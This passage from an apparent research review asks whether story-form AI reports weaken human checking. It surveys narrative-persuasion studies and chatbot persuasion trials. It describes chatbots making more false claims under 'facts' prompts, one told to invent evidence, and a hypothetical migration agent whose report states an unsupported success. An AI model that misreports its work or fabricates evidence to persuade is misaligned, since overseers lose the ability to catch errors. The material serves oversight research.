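The studies also reveal little about the effect of stories in particular unless they compare stories with another kind of text. In Fazio and colleagues' experiments, mentioned earlier, which made that comparison, people picked up more errors from lists than from stories. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* suggests that stories might do less harm because readers concentrate on how the events fit together and may not take in minor details, including false ones. That would protect people from a stray mistake about the capital of Australia. It would help much less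 with the migration report, because the unsupported claim that no customers were lost or duplicated is the story's happy ending, which readers are least likely to overlook.

### Whether absorption is the cause

Stories do not always change people's minds. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, ran the *X-Files* experiments that Adornetti criticised. In the first, 37 people in Belgium watched a 44-minute episode featuring alien contact, murdered witnesses and an elite plotting to rule the world. They then rated how far they agreed with three conspiracy beliefs from the episode, such as the belief that certain groups are hiding very advanced weapons technology. Another 41 people rated the same beliefs before watching. The last digit of each person's phone number determined their group.

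The people who had already watched the episode did not believe in conspiracies any more than those who hadn't. With so few participants, the study had only a 60% chance of detecting even a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. But a second study with 166 people also found no persuasive effect, and an analysis combining the two gave strong evidence against such an effect. The design can detect persuasion, because it came from an experiment in which people who had just seen *Camino*, a film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, had more negative attitudes to religion.

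The episode did not persuade viewers, but those already inclined to believe in conspiracies enjoyed it more. In the second study, this was because they found it more plausible and consistent. If Nera and colleagues had questioned only people who had already watched the episode, they would have found that the viewers who enjoyed it most also believed most in conspiracies, and they might have concluded that enjoyment made it persuasive.

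Most research on absorption is open to the same objection. In Green and Brock's three experiments with the murder story, students who were more absorbed agreed more with what the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. But people who already held these views may have found the story more gripping.

The circling result has the same weakness. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read a story about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion, and those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic. Readers who find a story realistic have less reason to circle anything in it. Noticing false notes could therefore have made readers less absorbed, rather than the other way around.

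Students who knew more about the subject of the fraternity story, or had relevant experience, were more absorbed in it. This could be a problem for oversight. An engineer who has fixed many failed imports is probably the best person to check the migration report, but may also be the most easily absorbed in it.

Green and Brock addressed this problem by asking 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the story. The students' earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they would be, but their absorption did predict how much they changed their minds about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. This makes it less likely that the students who reported being absorbed already agreed with the story. Some other difference between people could still explain both the absorption and the change, and 50 is a small sample.

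A better solution is to make some readers more absorbed than others and compare how much they check. In the circling experiment, some students were told to imagine themselves in the story like an actor preparing for a role, some simply to pay attention, and others to look for difficult words. Their absorption scores averaged 73.9, 70.7 and 65.0, respectively, but the differences were not reliable. The instructions had no reliable effect on how much students circled, either. This is only weak evidence that absorption doesn't affect checking, since the instructions barely changed absorption.

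The later experiment with the boy and the dog did change absorption, and students who were looking for difficult words agreed slightly less with the story. But they also seem to have taken in less of it. When they listed their thoughts, they mentioned an average of 1.1 elements of the story, compared with 1.9 for the other students. Once Green and Brock allowed for how well students remembered the story's facts, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable. They report no circling results from this experiment, and in the experiment that did measure checking, the instructions failed to change absorption. So neither experiment shows whether changing absorption affects checking.

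Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, name only this last experiment and the work by Escalas as earlier cases where deliberately changing people's absorption in a story also changed how persuasive it was, with absorption accounting for the effect. In other experiments, the attempt to change absorption failed, or absorption changed but persuasion did not.

Isberner and colleagues instead showed people a positive or negative review before they read a story about a strong main character. The reviews affected how absorbed people were and how much they identified with the character. Absorption and identification in turn accounted for a change in how much control readers felt they had over their own lives. This is good evidence that absorption can help a story change beliefs, although its effect is hard to separate from that of identifying with the character. The method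 would not work well in a study of checking, because a bad review encourages readers to look for faults.

An experimenter can also ignore absorption and assign who reads a story and who doesn't, as Krause and Rucker did. This can show whether the story makes a difference, but not why. A company deciding how its AI agents should report may find it more useful to know whether stories make a difference than why they do. It would need the reason mainly to choose a remedy, such as removing the first-person narrator or moving the evidence into one place.

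A company would also need a better measure of checking than readers' own reports of how much they argued with a text. A fair test would count the errors readers catch and the correct statements they wrongly reject. Marsh and Fazio's key-pressing task comes closest, because the researchers knew which statements were false. But all the students read stories, so the task can't show whether they would have caught more of the same errors in a list.

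## Meta-analyses and replications

People seem to resist stories slightly less than other messages. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined 15 results from nine experiments that compared the two directly. On average, resistance to stories was 0.21 standard deviations lower (d = 0.21). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who got the story would be less resistant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if stories made no difference.

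Resistance covers counterarguing and related reactions, such as resentment at being pushed. For counterarguing, Xu and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.13 from the same meta-analysis, which would raise the 56% to 57%.

None of these experiments counted missed errors. If a story lowered a reviewer's threshold for accepting answers by the same 0.21 standard deviations, a reviewer who used to accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would accept about 85% and 48%, missing eight more of every hundred errors. But nobody has shown that fewer objections on a questionnaire mean an equally large drop in the threshold, and the true figure could easily be zero.

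Ratcliff and Sun also found that people who were more engaged in a story tended to resist it less, but the correlation across 63 results from 25 studies was only −0.131, so engagement and resistance share less than 2% of their variation. The correlation also depended on the story's genre, length and medium, so a short status report may not work like a film. And as with the earlier experiments on absorption, people may be less engaged in a story because they object to it.

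Absorption is much more closely linked to agreement. Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, pooled 132 results from 76 articles on factors associated with absorption. Xu and colleagues report that the average correlation in that analysis between absorption and agreement with the story was 0.33. Van Laer and colleagues argue that stories persuade absorbed people "without careful evaluation of arguments".

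However, fewer objections can't explain much of that 0.33. If absorption persuaded people only by reducing their objections, we could predict the figure by multiplying the correlation between absorption and resistance (−0.131) by the one between resistance and persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of −0.18 between negative thoughts and persuasion, which predicts only 0.02. Even the strongest correlation that Xu and colleagues found between counterarguing and support for a policy, −0.88, predicts only 0.12. The calculation is rough because these figures come from different studies, but most of the link between absorption and agreement probably comes from something else, such as sympathy for the characters, or people finding a story more absorbing when they already agree with it.

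### How much more stories persuade

Researchers have measured persuasion far more often than counterarguing. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. Persuasion is a poor measure of checking, since people can change their minds after checking carefully. But a format that makes people check less should also make them easier to persuade.

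The average persuasive effect of stories depends on what researchers compare them with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that seeing a story correlated with holding the beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19) and intentions (0.17) it promoted, and with the matching behaviour (0.23), though only five studies measured behaviour. But as O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) point out in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, the comparison groups in those studies received no message or an irrelevant one, so the results show that a story persuades people more than no relevant message does. Someone who asks an AI a question will get a response either way, so the useful comparison is with a message that makes the same case without a story.

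Three meta-analyses make that comparison. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) covered 25 studies with 9,330 participants. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) used 14 studies that measured persuasion both immediately and after a delay of one day to six months. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) analysed 77 experiments with films, television and radio, 14 of which compared a story with a non-story that gave the same information. The table shows all the results converted to d.

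| Meta-analysis | Stories compared with | d | Story group more persuaded in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard (attitudes) | No message or an irrelevant one | 0.39 | 61% of pairs |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an irrelevant one | 0.24 | 57% |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-story health messages | 0.13 | 54% |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Non-story messages | 0.14 | 54% |
| Oschatz and Marker, after a delay | Non-story messages | 0.16 | 55% |
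| Rahmani and colleagues | Non-stories with the same information | 0.23 | 56% |

The 0.23 in the last row is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.60. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may be only slightly more persuasive than other messages, and that their main advantage may be that more people choose to watch or listen to them. That would hardly matter for a reviewer who has to read the report anyway.

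Beliefs are the most relevant outcome for oversight, because a reviewer has to decide whether statements are true. Stories had almost no advantage on this outcome. Oschatz and Marker found a difference of 0.02 in beliefs immediately after the message, and Rahmani and colleagues found one of 0.008. Stories had a larger advantage for attitudes and intentions in Oschatz and Marker's analysis. Both estimates for beliefs are imprecise. Most of the messages in Oschatz and Marker's studies were also about health and presumably accurate, so their result suggests that stories and non-stories convey information about equally well. People might still catch fewer false statements in one format than in the other.

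Oschatz and Marker also estimated how much of the stories' advantage came from absorption. Stories absorbed people more, by 0.21, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the immediate difference in persuasion and for no reliable part of the delayed difference. Few of the studies measured absorption, so this estimate could be too low. If it is roughly right, making an AI's stories less gripping would do little to make them less persuasive.

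It is also unclear how well these averages apply to text, the form most AI answers take. Shen and colleagues found a reliable effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, the immediate advantage of stories was larger in print (0.23) than in audio and video (0.08), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Both newer meta-analyses found larger effects in laboratories than in everyday settings. Oschatz and Marker found delayed effects of 0.36 in the laboratory and 0.11 in the field. Rahmani and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 0.32 to 0.11, when they compared stories with no message or an irrelevant message. An engineer's situation when reading reports at work is closer to that of the field studies, but reviewers, like laboratory participants, have to read what they are given.

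An AI can often give figures instead of a story, and the evidence that stories are more persuasive is weakest in that comparison. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 systematic reviews and found an overall advantage for stories, but mixed results when stories were compared with statistics. Which is more persuasive seems to depend partly on the outcome measured. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had the stronger effect on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) report a similar pattern for environmental messages in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, where stories raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act.

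Whether anecdotes or statistics persuade people more depends partly on how emotionally engaged they are. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found that statistics persuade people more than anecdotes when emotional engagement is low, for example when the threat is minor or the issue is unrelated to health. Statistics should therefore be more persuasive in a chatbot's answer about a database migration, but if the user has a worrying lump, an anecdote about another patient could well outweigh the figures.

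### What to expect from the next study

Study results can vary widely around their average. Two medicines might each lower blood pressure by five points on average, but one might lower it by four to six points in every trial, while the other lowers it by fifteen in some trials and raises it by five in others. A confidence interval gives only the plausible range for the average, so it does not show this difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore calculated prediction intervals, which give the plausible range for the result of a single new study.

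They reanalysed the data from Shen and colleagues and found an average correlation of 0.067 in favour of stories (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.105), so stories almost certainly have some advantage on average. But the prediction interval ran from −0.107 to 0.237. If the effects follow a normal curve, roughly one new comparison in five would favour the message without a story. For printed messages alone, the average was 0.055 and the prediction interval also extended below zero, to −0.127.

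Like stories, most choices that people make in writing persuasive messages can make a message either more or less persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 such choices, using 1,149 studies, and 28 of the prediction intervals included effects in both directions. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence in a message. More evidence made messages more persuasive by an average correlation of 0.225, with a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. These results give reason to doubt that the numbered migration report is the safer one. It mentions evidence after every claim, and on these figures a display of evidence persuades people more strongly and more reliably than a story does, which is a problem when the evidence doesn't support the claim.

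Small studies make the results harder to interpret. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, but the median in O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection was 161. A study of that size has about a one in four chance of detecting such an effect, so when a small experiment finds no difference between a story and a list, that is weak evidence that none exists. If journals are more likely to publish striking results, the published averages are probably too high, though neither Oschatz and Marker nor Rahmani and colleagues found clear signs of this in their collections.

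Most experiments also use only one story and one non-story. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to studying the difference between men and women by testing one man and one woman. To find out whether its engineers check stories less carefully, a company would need many engineers and many pairs of reports, on different jobs and with different errors.

### One story, three audiences

Xu and colleagues did the opposite and gave the same pair of messages to different groups of people. One message was a 671-word childcare story about two working parents, which described policies that would help such families. The other was a 521-word argument for the same policies, with the same wording where possible but no characters, plot or setting. Afterwards, people answered four questions about how much they had argued against the message, on a scale from 1 to 7.

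| | US public | State legislators | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 1,747 | 297 | 500 |
| Counterarguing after the story | 3.05 | 3.45 | 2.63 |
| Counterarguing after the non-story | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Effect of the story on counterarguing | d = 0.16 more | d = 0.32 more | No reliable difference |
| Effect of the story on absorption | d = 0.12 less | No reliable difference | d = 0.34 more |

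The story increased counterarguing in the first two groups, whereas the theories predict a decrease and Ratcliff and Sun found one on average. The increase among legislators was larger than the average decrease in that meta-analysis. The results for workers on Prolific, a paid survey website, came closest to the usual findings, and these workers are the most like the students and online volunteers in most earlier research. The story absorbed them more than the plain argument did, but they argued against both about equally, which counts against the claim that absorption reduces counterarguing.

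The results for the public fit that claim better, because people were less absorbed by the story and argued back more. But the story still persuaded people who had opposed the policies beforehand more than the plain argument did. In the researchers' statistical model, arguing back more lowered support for the policies by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and being less absorbed lowered it by another 0.02. Something else about the story, which can't be identified from the model, raised support by 0.24 points.

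This may be the study's most useful result for oversight. People can raise more objections to a message and still be more inclined to accept it. If a company asked its reviewers how critically they had read each report, they might say they felt more critical after reading stories, and the company might wrongly conclude that they were missing fewer errors.

By contrast, the story made the legislators less willing to promote the policies, apparently because of Republicans who had opposed them from the start. In Slater and Rouner's theory, a story should suppress counterarguing in such opponents, whatever their personal stake in the topic. Yet the story increased counterarguing most in the group with the largest personal stake.

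Xu and colleagues could rule out some explanations for the differences between the groups. The questionnaires were consistent in all three, and the Prolific workers clearly recognised the story as personal, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on that question, compared with 2.8 for the plain argument. Timing is harder to rule out, because the public and the legislators took part in 2019 and the Prolific workers in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. Politics may also have mattered, because people who already favour public childcare have few objections for a story to suppress or provoke, and 76% of the Prolific workers were Democrats or leaned that way, compared with 53% of the public.

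The researchers also left out everyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, as they had planned. This removed a third of the public sample and 29% of the legislators, but only 5% of the Prolific workers. The rule makes sense for studying how people respond to a text they have read, but in oversight, people who barely read the report are a large part of the problem. A story might affect them differently, for instance by getting them to read to the end.

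The legislators are still the closest this research comes to people who review things for a living. They have authority over public money, and voters can remove them if they use it badly. They probably knew the subject well, because every state was debating at least one policy of this kind at the time. In these ways they are more like a doctor or engineer who has to sign off on an AI's work than students or paid survey-takers are. Their answers show that a story does not necessarily make experienced, accountable people less critical.

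But the researchers did not ask the legislators to find mistakes, and planted none in the messages. Many legislators also had political reasons to reject the message, whereas the engineer wants the migration to have worked. The legislators are a better guide to reviewers who already distrust what the AI recommends, such as a doctor sceptical of a treatment. A story about a patient who recovered might provoke more objections from that doctor than the trial results would, even when the AI is right.

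## Persuasion experiments with AI-written stories and chatbots

People wrote all the stories in the experiments described so far. Researchers have since tested stories written by ChatGPT and had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of people. The ChatGPT stories are relevant to the second and third links of the argument, that stories absorb readers and that absorbed readers argue back less. The chatbot trials measured persuasion, which is not one of the four links, but in one trial about 9,700 of the conversations were with a chatbot instructed to tell stories.

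### Stories by ChatGPT

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three preregistered experiments comparing stories by ChatGPT (running on GPT-4) with human-written stories that social scientists had used in research and public campaigns. ChatGPT's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as well as the human ones did, and readers generally argued less against ChatGPT's stories.

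Chu and Liu compared stories by an AI with stories by human writers, and their result suggests that readers dispute an AI's story less than a person's. It leaves open whether readers would dispute an AI's list more than its story, which is what the engineer's employer needs to know.

ChatGPT's stories drew less counterarguing even though they were often no more absorbing, which also fits poorly with the idea that absorption stops people from arguing back. Something else probably reduced the counterarguing. Chu and Liu credit ChatGPT with linguistic competence and logical coherence, and readers have less to object to in a text with few clumsy sentences or gaps in logic. If that is the reason, a numbered list by the same model would also draw less counterarguing.

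An experiment with an even older model found that AI stories were less absorbing than students' stories. For *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes and no internet access. In September 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote a story on each of the same topics. Each of 380 people then read one of the 200 stories. Those who read an AI story felt less absorbed than those who read a student's story, but found it just as novel and entertaining.

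The study used 100 stories on each side, so this result can't depend on one unusually good or bad story, which is a risk in most research on narrative persuasion. However, the human authors were amateurs, and today's models write much better than GPT-3.5 did.

ChatGPT's stories contained fewer personal pronouns than the students' stories, and this statistically accounted for the difference in absorption. The researchers didn't test this by adding or removing pronouns, so the cause could be a related feature, such as how closely a story follows one character. If pronouns matter, an agent's account of its own work could be more absorbing than ChatGPT's early fiction, because agents often write in the first person. The migration story, for example, uses "I" eight times in just over a hundred words.

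Some of Appel and Chu's readers did not know who had written the text, whereas the engineer knows that an AI agent wrote the migration report. Knowing this seems to make a story less effective. When Chu and Liu labelled stories as AI-generated, readers were less absorbed and argued back more. Appel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such labels reduced absorption by about 0.45 standard deviations, though the effect was smaller for science fiction.

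The extra objections may not help a reviewer much, since someone who distrusts AI could object more to true and false claims alike.

Labels also seem to matter less when the text is an argument. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling a message as written by an AI or a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, even though most people believed the label. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* covers experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

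Perhaps readers expect the writer of a story to have life experience, and expect this less of someone making an argument. Chu and Liu name the lack of such experience as one of ChatGPT's weaknesses. A status report falls somewhere between a story and an argument. The migration agent did run the import, even if readers doubt its claim to have "worried", so knowing that an AI wrote the report may put them off less than it would with fiction.

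Making an AI's stories more vivid may not make them more persuasive, either. *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?* tested AI-generated stories about civic life on 321 college students. Students who listened to five of the stories came to see supporters of the opposing party more favourably. Some students, chosen at random, heard versions with more description and more emotive language, but these did not change attitudes any further. How much students felt for the characters from the other party seemed to matter more.

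We would expect a gain from the vivid versions under the transportation-imagery model, which attributes much of a story's influence to mental pictures. But a study of this size could easily miss a small gain, and this one measured what students thought of their opponents, not whether they disputed anything in the stories.

### A chatbot with instructions to tell stories

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested storytelling on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 participants in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models. In most conversations, the model tried to persuade the person of a position on one of 707 political issues, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers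 compared their ratings with those of a control group that no chatbot had tried to persuade.

The chatbot received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The facts prompt told it to lead with evidence, cite studies and focus on information the person was unlikely to know. Other prompts told it to argue like a debater, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen at length before making its case.

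The storytelling prompt instructed the chatbot to tell a brief, sympathetic personal story near the start, with emotional details, a conflict and a resolution. It also told the chatbot to "weave relevant facts naturally into stories" and invite the person to share similar experiences.

The table shows how much more or less persuasive the storytelling and facts prompts were than the basic prompt, on the 100-point scale. It also gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. People in the first experiment had two conversations.

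| | Storytelling v. basic | Facts v. basic | Claims, basic | Claims, storytelling | Claims, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, conversation 1 | −0.64 | +1.41 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Experiment 1, conversation 2 | +0.75 | +2.65 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Experiment 2 | +0.32 | +2.05 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Experiment 3 | −0.80 | +2.81 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 21.8 |
| Weighted average | −0.02 | +2.29 | – | – | – |

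On average, telling a chatbot to use stories made it no more or less persuasive than the basic prompt did (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to +0.4 points). The storytelling chatbots were still persuasive, since the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The facts prompt moved them by 10.6 points, and even the upper end of the storytelling interval is a small fraction of that 2.3-point gain over the basic prompt.

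If stories greatly weakened people's resistance, this trial should have shown it. The chatbots promoted political positions that many participants rejected, and according to Slater and Rouner's theory, this is where stories have the greatest advantage over argument. Some weakness in the storytelling prompt could have cancelled out a large effect on resistance, but that would be quite a coincidence.

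The four storytelling results vary somewhat more than chance would usually produce, so the average may hide real differences. The best result came from conversations with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the worst came from the third experiment, which included newer models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. None of the four differs reliably from zero, and they don't show which models tell persuasive stories.

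In the third experiment, the storytelling chatbots made 6.9 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 for the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims should have made the storytelling chatbots about 0.8 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, but they were 0.8 points less persuasive. Facts may be less persuasive inside a story, as the strong facts about the Moonstone phone were. But the 0.3 is an average over prompts that differed in many other ways, and a gap this size might be noise.

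The trial did not measure absorption directly, but conversation length is a rough sign of interest, because people could leave after two turns and still be paid, or stay for up to ten. In the first experiment, people sent the storytelling chatbot an average of 6.8 messages in their first conversation and 6.7 in their second, compared with 7.0 and 6.6 for the basic chatbot. The stories evidently did not keep people talking much longer, although some people may stay in a conversation because they want to argue.

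Stories might work better in other settings for several reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathic than a human storyteller, and they stress that their results don't show storytelling to be less effective in general. The prompt also told chatbots to make the story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person", rather than about themselves. The models had presumably spoken to no such person, so they had to make one up, and some participants may have realized this. The migration agent doesn't have this problem, because it is writing about work it did.

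The comparison with the basic prompt could also understate the effect of stories, since a chatbot given that prompt may tell some anyway. The result applies to conversations, whereas the engineer reads a finished report. The researchers also tested finished 200-word messages, which moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. They did not assign those messages a strategy, so the trial can't show whether a story would have made them more persuasive.

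### Chatbots without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots become less persuasive without facts in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They ran trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which each chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates. Some chatbots could use facts and reasoned argument, while others were instructed to avoid both.

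Avoiding facts made the clearest difference for the Canadian chatbots that favoured Pierre Poilievre. Those that used facts raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for those that avoided facts. Avoiding facts made no reliable difference to how people said they would vote when the chatbots favoured his rival Mark Carney or either candidate in Poland.

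The prompts for both kinds of chatbot asked for analogies, metaphors and a "succinct yet powerful narrative". The chatbots without facts were therefore told to use most of the techniques of vivid writing, and they still did worse in the Poilievre conversations. But "narrative" in such a prompt may mean little more than a coherent case, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of facts than about the effect of stories.

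Another part of the Polish trial comes closer to testing storytelling. Lin and colleagues compared their main chatbot with a version that used much the same strategies. Only the main chatbot's prompt called for storytelling, so the two differed in how much they told stories. Their effects on which candidate people chose did not reliably differ.

The turnout results for the two candidates' supporters went in opposite directions. Talking with the main chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, compared with talking to his opponent's chatbot. This effect was 6.0 points weaker in the version with less storytelling. Among supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, the corresponding effect was 5.8 points stronger with less storytelling. Because these results conflict, it would be unwise to attribute either one to the stories. Lin and colleagues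 also defined storytelling broadly, including hypothetical scenarios and examples from daily life as well as stories about people.

A prompt that calls for facts doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive, either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused Hackenburg's facts prompt with newer models. In August 2025, chatbots argued with Americans about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who agreed with them by 19.6 percentage points with the facts prompt and 21.0 with a plain prompt. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3.

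With the facts prompt, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the effects of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points. From this experiment and a second one in November 2025, Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less persuasive. One possible explanation is that newer models already supply plenty of facts when asked to persuade. In the August experiment, the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words per conversation, even though half had no instructions on how to persuade.

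Chen and colleagues did not instruct any chatbot to tell stories, so their results weaken the case for dense facts without strengthening the case for stories. Their results also make it risky to assume that Hackenburg's null result for storytelling applies to the models of late 2026.

It is also unclear why facts work so well for chatbots in particular. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the Hackenburg and Lin trials, contrasts their results with evidence that information is not the main way people persuade each other. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher calls the reason an open question. Few people can produce a relevant statistic on almost any subject within seconds, as a chatbot can, but almost anyone can tell a story about someone they know.

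### More facts and more errors

The facts prompt also led chatbots to make more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not. The next table compares the facts prompt with all the other prompts in the third experiment. The number of false claims is estimated from the two rows above.

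| | GPT-4o, March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation, facts v. other | 27.8 v. 9.4 | 22.3 v. 8.3 | 10.9 v. 2.9 | 35.3 v. 13.0 |
| Share rated accurate, facts v. other | 62% v. 78% | 72% v. 82% | 84% v. 90% | 45% v. 73% |
| False claims per conversation, facts v. other | 10.5 v. 2.0 | 6.2 v. 1.5 | 1.7 v. 0.3 | 19.4 v. 3.5 |
| Effect on opinion in points, facts v. other | 15.4 v. 11.8 | 15.5 v. 10.5 | 10.4 v. 8.5 | 11.8 v. 9.0 |

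With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about ten false claims per conversation instead of two. It made more claims of every kind, and a larger share of them were wrong.

Other ways of making chatbots more persuasive often made their claims less accurate too. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, the open-source chatbots became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

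The false claims seem more like a by-product of the chatbots trying to say so much than the reason people were persuaded. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told one chatbot to make up evidence whenever a lie might work better than the truth. It made slightly more false claims than a chatbot with the ordinary facts prompt, but it was no more persuasive.

A chatbot that avoids facts and speaks in generalities can still get things wrong, and general statements are harder to look up. In Lin's Canadian trial, the chatbots' statements were on average 4.7 points less accurate, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they were told not to use facts. In Poland, the difference was too small to be reliable.

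A long list of facts may be at least as hard for a reviewer to check as a story. Conversations in the Hackenburg trials lasted nine minutes on average, which allows less than 20 seconds per claim for 28 claims, or about a minute per claim for nine, including time to read and reply. If someone told the migration agent to make its reports more convincing, it might turn five numbered claims into thirty, and the engineer would have to find the unsupported one among them.

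A fact-checker can't look up an anonymous person from an online chat, so a storytelling chatbot could base much of its argument on an invented witness without affecting its accuracy score. Similarly, in the migration story, the engineer can count the rejected records but may find nothing in the logs to confirm "I opened twenty."

### Persuasion without a lapse in checking

How much a message persuades people doesn't show how much they checked it. Suppose each claim a person believes moves their opinion by 0.3 points, and a chatbot makes 20 claims, six of them false. A reader who believes all 20 moves by 6 points. Another reader looks up all 20, rejects the six false ones and moves by 4.2 points. A third reads a story with three claims, one of them false, believes them all without checking and moves by 0.9 points. The reader who checked all the chatbot's claims was persuaded more than four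 times as much as the story's reader, who checked nothing.

The facts prompt's 2.3-point advantage could therefore have come from people who weighed the evidence and found most of it sound, or from people who gave up checking because there was too much of it. The null result for storytelling is also ambiguous, because stories might have made people check less while giving them fewer reasons to change their minds, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

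One of Hackenburg's analyses bears indirectly on whether people could tell true claims from false ones. The researchers tested whether chatbots were more persuasive when more of their claims were false, after allowing for the total number of claims, and found no sign of it in any experiment. That result is compatible with false claims being just as persuasive as true ones, in which case people were probably not telling them apart, or less persuasive, in which case people were catching at least some of them. The analysis also compared whole groups of conversations, so it can't show what any one person noticed.

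The trials offer some evidence against the theory that stories disarm people by hiding the intent to persuade. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it succeeded anyway. Hackenburg's chatbots were told not to reveal their aim, but those that argued openly like debaters were 1.3 points more persuasive than those with the basic prompt, while the storytellers had no advantage. If people mainly resist messages that look like persuasion, the storytellers should have done better than the debaters.

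Hackenburg and colleagues had most of what they needed to measure checking: the text of every conversation, an accuracy rating for every claim, and thousands of people who had talked with chatbots under each prompt. If they had also shown people some of the claims afterwards and asked which ones they believed, they could have calculated a separate d-prime for the storytelling and facts prompts.

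## Experiments on AI predictions explained in prose

A prediction that a student will fail a class turns out to be right or wrong, unlike an opinion about the minimum wage. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions can therefore count how often people accept a wrong answer, which is what a company needs to know about its reviewers. Their experiments test the last step of the argument, that errors get through review, but generally don't measure absorption or counterarguing. The explanations these researchers call "narratives" also rarely tell a story.

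### Predictions with and without reasons

For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether students would pass a class, and four judged whether Americans earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person, such as a student's study time and absences, and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time.

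For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write in no particular style, in "a persuasive style", or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The text appeared one word at a time so that people would read it. After six practice cases, participants judged 20 more and learned after each one whether they had been right.

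Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four conditions (p = .44). How often people followed the AI did differ (p = .03), but not in the expected order. People followed it more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The evidence for an increase with the persuasive explanation was weaker (p < .09), and the increase was smaller with propaganda.

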